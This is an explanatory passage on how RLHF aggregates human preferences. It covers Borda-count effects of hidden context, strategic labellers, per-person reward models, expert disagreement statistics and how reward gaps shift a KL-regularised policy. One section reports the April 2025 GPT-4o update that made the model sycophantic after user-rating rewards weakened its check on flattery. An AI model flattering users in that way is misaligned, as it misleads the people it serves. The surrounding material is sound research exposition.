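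"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a reward model fitted to pooled labels with hidden context (influences on the labels that the model can't see, such as who gave them) ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

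Suppose 60% of the people who judge answers about back pain are healthy, 40% have kidney disease, and the data doesn't record who is in which group. They compare three answers: plain ibuprofen, ibuprofen after a question about the kidneys, and an instruction to see a doctor. Healthy people prefer them in that order. People with kidney disease rank the kidney question first, the doctor second and plain ibuprofen last. The table gives the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others.

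| Answer | Preferred to plain ibuprofen | Preferred to kidney question | Preferred to seeing a doctor | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ibuprofen | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Kidney question first | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| See a doctor | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The kidney question gets the highest reward, although most people prefer plain ibuprofen to it. With plain ibuprofen set to zero, the fitted reward is about 0.31 for the kidney question and −1.24 for seeing a doctor. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the kidney question to plain ibuprofen, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out the doctor answer, plain ibuprofen would have won by 60% to 40%. The outcome of a pooled vote depends on which losing answers the developer includes, as well as on who votes.

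In this example the rule happens to protect people with kidney disease, but it stops doing so once more than two-thirds of the labellers are healthy. If 80% are healthy, plain ibuprofen ranks above the kidney question, with Borda counts of 80% and 60%, even though one extra question is a small inconvenience to a healthy person and the harm to someone with kidney disease could be serious. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons, without the strength of each preference, can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

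Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less, which harms the few who need it. Weighting people by the strength of their preferences is also risky, because it gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that hidden context can be harmless. When it acts like random noise that is similar for every answer, pooled labels generally rank answers by average benefit.

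"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes detecting hidden context by having the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people are judging the answer by different standards. The paper reports a test on a public Anthropic dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

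The ranges can also make a reward more cautious. Given one safe and one harmful answer to each of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range lowered this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs no record of who gave each label. It might help the kidney specialist if her objections produced a wide range for the plain ibuprofen answer, but a single label among thousands may not be enough.

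### Labellers who try to steer the result

Because the Borda count depends on every comparison, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with 60% healthy labellers, if the healthy ones falsely claim to prefer seeing a doctor over answering the kidney question, the Borda count of the kidney question falls from 70% to 40%, and plain ibuprofen, their real favourite, wins.

Experts can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each want the final policy to suit their own reward. One of its examples can be adapted to medicine. Suppose a specialist cares only about caution and a generalist only about brevity. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, and answer B has 0.75 units of caution and none of brevity. With honest labels, A has a total value of 1 and B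 has 0.75, so A wins. If the specialist labels as though she disliked brevity as strongly as she values caution, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the generalist gets nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one such labeller can make a standard method's policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also proved a limit on strategyproof methods, in which no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. Without further assumptions, any such method with k labellers can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Putting one specialist in sole charge of a domain would therefore remove her incentive to exaggerate, but also everyone else's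 influence.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a compromise under added assumptions. Their method fits a separate reward to each labeller, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeller provides more data, and with enough labellers and labels the policy approaches the best one for the group. The method requires a record of who gave each label and data from each person that covers the range of possible policies. It also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. It is supported by proofs under these assumptions, not by trials with language models.

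Extreme values barely affect a median, so one liar can't move it much, but neither can one person who knows something the others don't. If the specialist puts a weight of 5 on the kidney question and nine generalists put a weight of 0, the mean is 0.5 but the median is 0.

### Keeping several rewards instead of one

A developer can also avoid the vote by keeping people's preferences apart. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, begin with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward can at best satisfy 51% of them. Their model learns a shared set of features from everyone's labels and a separate set of weights w for each person h:

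r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

Training requires an identifier for each labeller. To fit the model to a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and learns only that person's weights. About 30 comparisons were enough for this in the researchers' tests.

Those tests used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 61,000 training examples from a public dataset. The people were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each new person, the model predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each person didn't help either, which suggests that pooling had already lost the differences between people. In a more realistic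 test, existing reward models stood in for groups of users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a model's error on its training labels can differ from its error across the whole population. When the number of labellers is large, the bound is roughly proportional to

√[ (W/n + B) / m ]

where m is the number of labellers and n the number of labels from each. W is the average variation in the loss within one labeller's judgments, and B is the variation in average loss from one labeller to another. More labels per person reduce the effect of W but leave B untouched. A thousand labels from one kidney specialist can establish her preferences very precisely without showing how far anyone else shares them.

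With separate weights, the developer must also decide whose to use when a new user asks about a sore knee. The method treats the kidney specialist's judgments as personal taste. If she knows a fact that the user doesn't, the user's own weights may not favour the answer that would protect him.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models without using labeller identifiers. They aim for the weighted share of models preferring each of any two answers to match the share of people who prefer it. If one labeller in ten prefers the answer that includes the kidney question, reward models with a tenth of the total weight should prefer it too. They proved that a small set can approximately match these shares, and their trained sets matched them more closely than the best possible single reward.

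The method needs several people's judgments on the same pair, since one label can't show what share of people prefer each answer. Once the developer has trained a policy on each reward, the system can show users several answers, pick the policy that suits a stated preference, or choose a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Showing several answers would at least let the user see the specialist's warning. Random choice makes sense for stories but would be a poor way to answer questions about ibuprofen, because only about one user in ten would be asked about kidney disease, whether or not they had it.

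Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree sharply with most people, with a limited loss of accuracy. This is useful against extreme views, but it could also remove a reward model that reflects a lone specialist's knowledge.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Comparing two answers produces a winner even when the labeller would have accepted both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF may therefore create some of the agreement it appears to measure. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark which of three answers to each prompt they found acceptable, with no limit on how many they could mark. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, many of which concerned religion, language or politics.

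On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three judges. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the others. Chua and colleagues give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. One could defend either 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weak evidence that people were applying distinct and coherent standards. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The evidence for such standards comes from participants' written reasons, of which Chua and colleagues give examples. They also did not train a reward model. A reward model can give two good answers nearly equal scores if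 labellers split evenly between them, so pooling labels doesn't have to discard the runner-up.

Forcing a choice between two acceptable replies is a problem even when the labeller is a specialist. A kidney specialist might accept both a reply that asks about kidney disease and one that recommends paracetamol, a painkiller generally safer for the kidneys. If the interface makes her choose one, the loss function penalises the other, and if nobody else labels that pair, nothing in the data corrects this. An interface that let her mark both as acceptable would at least record her actual view.

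### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Aggregate data can also outweigh expert judgment outside the reward model, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

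The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A user who enjoys being praised for a bad plan may give the answer a thumbs-up, and when many users do this, their errors are not independent.

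Before the release, OpenAI also had expert testers talk to the model, and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update based on the user data, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

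## Whether another specialist would have given the same correction

Only some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the GPT-4o update felt off. Experts often judge the same answer differently, so what a model learns about painkillers may depend on which kidney specialist the developer hired. Another specialist might have accepted the short ibuprofen answer for a man who mentioned no illness, or rejected both answers. To find out how often experts disagree, researchers have several of them judge the same answers separately and measure their inter-rater reliability, which is how closely their ratings match after allowing for chance or for differences between raters.

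### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. Suppose two specialists each approve 80% of answers at random, without reading them. They both approve 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time.

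Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two specialists do read the answers and agree on 80% of them, kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which means their agreement is less than two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

Kappa becomes erratic when nearly every answer gets the same rating, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can lower it sharply. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored an AI system's summaries of legal reasoning from 1 to 5. Most summaries got the same high marks, so the researchers warn that kappa is uninformative by itself and rely on another chance-corrected statistic, Gwet's AC2, which never fell below 0.93. The annotators clearly agreed that the summaries were good, but they had few bad ones to disagree about.

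For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in scores into three parts, and gives the share that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_raters is the variation caused by some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is the remaining variation. An ICC of 1 means that raters always agree on an answer's score. A common guideline classes values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as excellent.

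Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if ratings of the same answer differ more than ratings drawn at random. Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

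### Early evidence from InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of whether a reward model can predict the preferences of people whose choices it wasn't trained on. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the held-out group. Pairs of labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted an unfamiliar labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller's choices would have.

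OpenAI also hired a second set of labellers who produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labellers did.

These results suggest that a developer can replace one contractor with another and get much the same reward model. But each model in the first test had learned from roughly 30 people who had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that one kidney specialist's choices predict another's. A misconception shared by all the contractors would also have made their choices easier to predict.

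### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, directly tested agreement among specialists. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, drinking and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, giving 360 answers.

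Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they studied the rating scales, practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored each answer on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with the full rubric on screen.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
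|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
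| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The single-rater ICCs in the table are all poor. The pooled value of 0.269 means only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

The psychiatrists differed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of their scores from the mean of the three, was 0.602 for hallucinations and 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, followed by 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that experts disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. The ranking supports this, but the psychiatrists disagreed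 a good deal on every topic, and the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.137 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer explains the model's limits and when the user should see a professional. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

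In interviews afterwards, the three described different outlooks. A's first concern was whether an answer could hurt someone, and A generally passed answers that couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could fail. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Since a model has no access to these, C gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

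Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and they doubt that more calibration would have made them agree.

### How much of the disagreement is philosophy

The scores support some parts of that conclusion better than others, partly because the paper describes its harm scales in two opposite ways. In the rubric the psychiatrists saw, a severity score of 5 means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. But in their results, Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as meaning more harm, and infer from C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 that C found the answers the most harmful. If C followed the rubric, C found them the safest, and the complaint would be that harmless answers lacked empathy and a proper disclaimer. That outlook is also coherent, but it isn't the one the paper describes. The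 reliability figures are unaffected, because reversing a scale for everyone doesn't change how much they agree.

Jafari and colleagues also interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low, but a steady difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater was responding to the answers. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together.

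The wording of the rubric may explain part of C's strictness. For boundaries, a score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. An answer that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, and A and C may have handled this gap differently. A more precise rubric could have specified how to score such an answer, but its author would first have had to decide whether a model must always remind people that it is an AI. The two psychiatrists would then have agreed because they were following the author's decision.

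More practice might also have reduced the disagreement, though it probably wouldn't have removed it. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement, measured by kappa, was still only 0.45 to 0.64.

The ICC can also be low because the answers are alike. Four capable models wrote these answers, and the average harm scores suggest that most were fairly safe, so there may have been few real differences for the psychiatrists to agree about. The same three people might well agree about an answer that gave a suicidal user a lethal dose, so their low ICC is weak evidence about psychiatrists' judgment in general. It is more relevant to RLHF, where people often compare answers from a single model that are just as similar.

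The study has other limits, which Jafari and colleagues mostly acknowledge. With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, nobody can separate an outlook from one person's habits. In the interviews, the psychiatrists were explaining scores they had already given. The users were invented, and the psychiatrists judged each answer without a longer conversation or any medical history. Clinicians seeing a real patient might agree more. But labellers who judge a model's answers also often have only a short text to go on, so much training data has the same limit. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

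### Averaging more experts

A developer can reduce the effect of individual differences by having several experts rate each answer and taking the average. If ρ is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is

ICC_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, which matches the table. To reach 0.75, the developer would need nine psychiatrists to rate every answer, or 32 for boundaries, where the ICC is 0.087.

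A high ICC for an average means that another panel of the same size, drawn from the same profession, would produce similar averages, but it doesn't mean that any member of the panel would agree with them. If A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, which neither psychiatrist thought it was. A hundred psychiatrists split evenly between A's standard and C's would also produce a very stable average of 3. A model trained towards that score could learn to add a vague disclaimer that A would find unnecessary and C would find inadequate.

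Turning each psychiatrist's scores into preference pairs avoids part of this problem, because a strict rater's scores are compared only with each other. But C's boundaries scores would tie on about 85% of pairs, so most of the usable pairs would probably come from A and B. C's standard would have little influence simply because few answers met it. To weight the psychiatrists by reliability, using the methods described earlier, the developer would have to decide whose standard counts as reliable.

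Experts can also agree and be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared how people and language models label text by theme. For several themes, the two human coders agreed fairly well, but an independent expert who didn't know the source of the labels more often preferred the model's. Both coders had applied those labels too narrowly.

### Disagreement among 186 doctors

A much larger dataset comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, which includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two judges. Since physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone. Their actual agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa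 of a little under 0.4.

The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on neither. Few of these physicians can therefore have been consistently much stricter than their colleagues, as C was about boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

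This doesn't rule out differences in outlook. A doctor who is strict about painkillers but relaxed about rashes would look average overall, and that variation would be part of the 81.8%, along with carelessness and random changes of mind. No physician in the dataset judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate these causes.

Judges disagreed more often when the user's message was missing information. An earlier group of physicians had marked which messages lacked context or were ambiguous, and judges disagreed in 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, so that no extra detail from the user would have resolved it.

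The man with the backache, for example, doesn't mention whether his kidneys are healthy. One of the three psychiatrists said in an interview that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer and may imagine different people. Filling in such details should reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these categories of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

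### Law, code and science

In other professions, how often specialists agree depends heavily on what they are asked. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, asked specialists whether each piece of work met criteria that the researchers had narrowed to facts, quantities and structure. The specialists agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% expected by chance.

Lawyers agree less when they have to weigh an argument. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers reached an alpha of 0.74 when marking models' answers to Greek bar exam questions. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70 but differed by almost two points on average. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.651 among lawyers and law students judging whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act, and calls this too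 low for strong conclusions. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), alpha was only 0.10 when five annotators judged whether a simplified legal text kept its legal meaning, partly because two of them regularly differed from the rest.

These studies used different scales and raters, so the order is only a rough guide. Raters seem to agree more when they break a judgment into smaller ones. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they judged each point in an answer separately instead of scoring the whole answer out of five.

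The choice of statistic also affects the result in research on code. In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025), eight reviewers compared 100 pairs of programs, and on average each matched the majority view 82.9% of the time. But each reviewer's own vote counts towards the majority, so eight people choosing between two options by coin toss would match it about 64% of the time. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers rated rewritten code, and their agreement was only fair to moderate on a standard scale.

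Scientists often make different criticisms of the same paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points another had raised. The study also cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where a second committee rejected about half the papers the first had accepted. Two kidney specialists could likewise agree that an answer is bad and still correct different things in it.

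The closest parallel to a preference pair is in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on work from many occupations. Professionals compared finished pieces of work from their own field, spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed 71% of the time. If one item in each pair was really better and the professionals erred independently, each would have been right about 82% of the time. But agreement would also be 71% if 82% of professionals held one standard, 18% held the opposite one, and nobody made a mistake. Asking the same people again could help distinguish these explanations, because they should often change a careless choice but not one based on a firm standard.

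### Asking experts for their criteria

If experts have different standards, a developer could ask each of them to write theirs down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps a model imitate a particular expert. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored AI-generated business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals.

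The researchers then tried to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, give exactly the same scores as each expert. In the zero-shot condition, the model had only the proposal and a description of the dimension. Few-shot prompting added some of the expert's scored examples, and fine-tuning trained the model on them. Model editing made small, targeted changes to the weights to insert information about the expert. The last two columns of the table show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when that information also included the expert's criteria, or the criteria and the reasons.

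| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuning | Editing, background only | With criteria | With criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.78% | 41.81% | 34.15% | 33.78% | +2.03 | +1.63 |
| B | 23.19% | 43.54% | 43.54% | 31.88% | −2.89 | −5.79 |
| C | 2.33% | 10.91% | 29.09% | 23.26% | −2.33 | 0.00 |
| D | 9.38% | 30.41% | 45.92% | 20.31% | 0.00 | −4.69 |
| E | 17.54% | 22.78% | 21.51% | 22.81% | −3.51 | −3.51 |
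| F | 15.32% | 22.51% | 27.75% | 28.23% | −0.81 | −3.23 |
| G | 15.00% | 19.05% | 30.95% | 31.67% | −13.34 | −10.00 |
| H | 14.44% | 30.25% | 32.77% | 34.44% | −3.33 | −7.77 |
| I | 14.29% | 22.45% | 33.67% | 38.57% | −4.28 | −12.86 |

Some experts were much easier to imitate than others. The best method for expert D matched 46% of the scores, while the best for expert E matched 23%. Adding criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues think this is because much of an expert's judgment is tacit, meaning the expert can't put it into words.

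Most of the losses amount to only a few test scores. Expert C's editing percentage of 23.26%, for example, is 10 out of 43 scores, so the loss of 2.33 points is a single score. Adding the criteria reduced the number of correct scores by one to three for six of the seven experts whose results fell, and by eight for expert G. The net loss across all nine experts is 17 out of 725. If the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time. So the criteria clearly didn't help, but the evidence that they did harm is weak.

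Tacit knowledge could explain why written criteria add nothing. It explains worse results less well, since even an incomplete description should contain something useful. The editing method may be the cause. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change single facts, and a set of scoring rules is a different kind of information. Lin and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison with putting the criteria in the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model might also apply them poorly even there.

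The small number of examples is another possible cause. A single edit raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on which example the researchers used. Timing could also matter, because the experts described their criteria after scoring. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions may be rationalisations of earlier choices.

Exact matching may also make the experts look harder to imitate than they are. Before any editing, the model matched only 1.19% of the scores for innovativeness, worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. It was probably using a part of the scale that the experts avoided. A model that scores every proposal two points too high gets every score wrong but ranks the proposals perfectly, and a reward model only has to get the ranking right. A better test of tacit knowledge would be to have experts write down their criteria before scoring,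 put those criteria in a stronger model's prompt, and check whether the model ranks proposals as the experts do.

Lin and colleagues also had experts score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. They don't give the number of scores, but it may have been very small, since all the percentages are multiples of one eighth. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The kidney specialist might not repeat her own correction either. A developer could check by including a few of her earlier pairs in a later week's work, without marking them as repeats.

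## How the changed reward changes the model's answers

Suppose that, after pooling, the kidney specialist's correction still leads the reward model to score an answer that asks about the kidneys one point higher than a similar answer that doesn't. That gap corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge prefers the answer that asks. Suppose also that the reference model asks about kidneys in 5% of its answers about painkillers. How often the trained policy asks depends largely on how close the developer keeps it to the reference model.

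### The objective and its solution

For each prompt x, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement, as in DPO, and is unrelated to a labeller's rationality. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a policy trained only to raise the score could collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

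The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* ). π* is the best policy because the first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

For two kinds of answer whose scores differ by a fixed gap, the solution reduces to a rule about odds:

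new odds = old odds × exp( gap / β )

A rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the policy asks about kidneys in 28% of its answers. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it asks in more than 99.9% of them. The table also gives the result for a behaviour that starts out much rarer.

| β | Final rate, starting from 5% | Final rate, starting from 0.01% |
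|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 69% |

The jump comes from the penalty, which is β times the divergence. Asking every time would raise the average score by 0.95 and bring the divergence to ln 20, or about 3.0. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be only 0.3 points, well below the gain. At β = 0.5 it would be 1.5 points, which is more than the gain, so the best policy asks far less often.

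A modest preference can thus become near-universal behaviour, and a minority view can nearly disappear. When nine generalists outvoted the specialist, the fitted gap was −2.2. At β = 0.5, that gap reduces the share of answers that ask the kidney question from 5% to less than 0.1%, although one labeller in ten wanted it. The same process amplifies accidental lessons. The longer soup recipe scored half a point higher than the shorter one, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by almost 150.

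Small technical choices also affect how often the policy asks. When the specialist was the only labeller, her answer's lead settled at 1.6 or 3.4 points, depending on how strongly the developer regularised the reward model. At β = 0.5, the policy asks in just under 60% of answers with the smaller lead and about 98% with the larger one.

### Behaviour that training never samples

Developers can't apply the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. They approximate it with reinforcement learning, which uses only answers the policy generates during training. An answer the policy never generates gets no score, so training can't reinforce it directly.

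Suppose only one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers includes a question about kidneys. According to the table, 69% of the ideal policy's answers would include it at β = 0.1. Now suppose the training set contains 125 prompts about painkillers and the policy generates 64 answers to each. If the policy doesn't change in the meantime, the expected number of answers with the kidney question is 0.8. There is a 45% chance that none of the 8,000 answers includes it, in which case even a very high reward for the question would have no effect on the policy.

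Training on other prompts may help by making the model more likely to ask about a user's health in general. The kidney question may then become common enough to appear in the samples, but the developer can't count on this. When the specialist compares two of the model's own answers, the model can already produce the better one. If she wants something the model almost never does, rewriting an answer may be more useful, because supervised fine-tuning can make the behaviour common enough to appear during reinforcement learning.

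### One step of group-based training

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually trains an additional network to predict each answer's score and reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Lambert notes that this saves the memory the additional network would need. But developers often sample many more answers per prompt with GRPO, because an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

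Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the man with the backache. Two include the kidney question and score 2, and the other six score 1. GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The eight rewards have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the two answers that include the question get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the two answers and lowers it for every token in the other six. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one step, and a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. DeepSeekMath used 64 sampled answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

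In this basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If both answers with the kidney question also include a general warning about medicines, training reinforces the warning as much as the question. The algorithm can separate them only when some sampled answers have one without the other and the reward model scores those answers differently.

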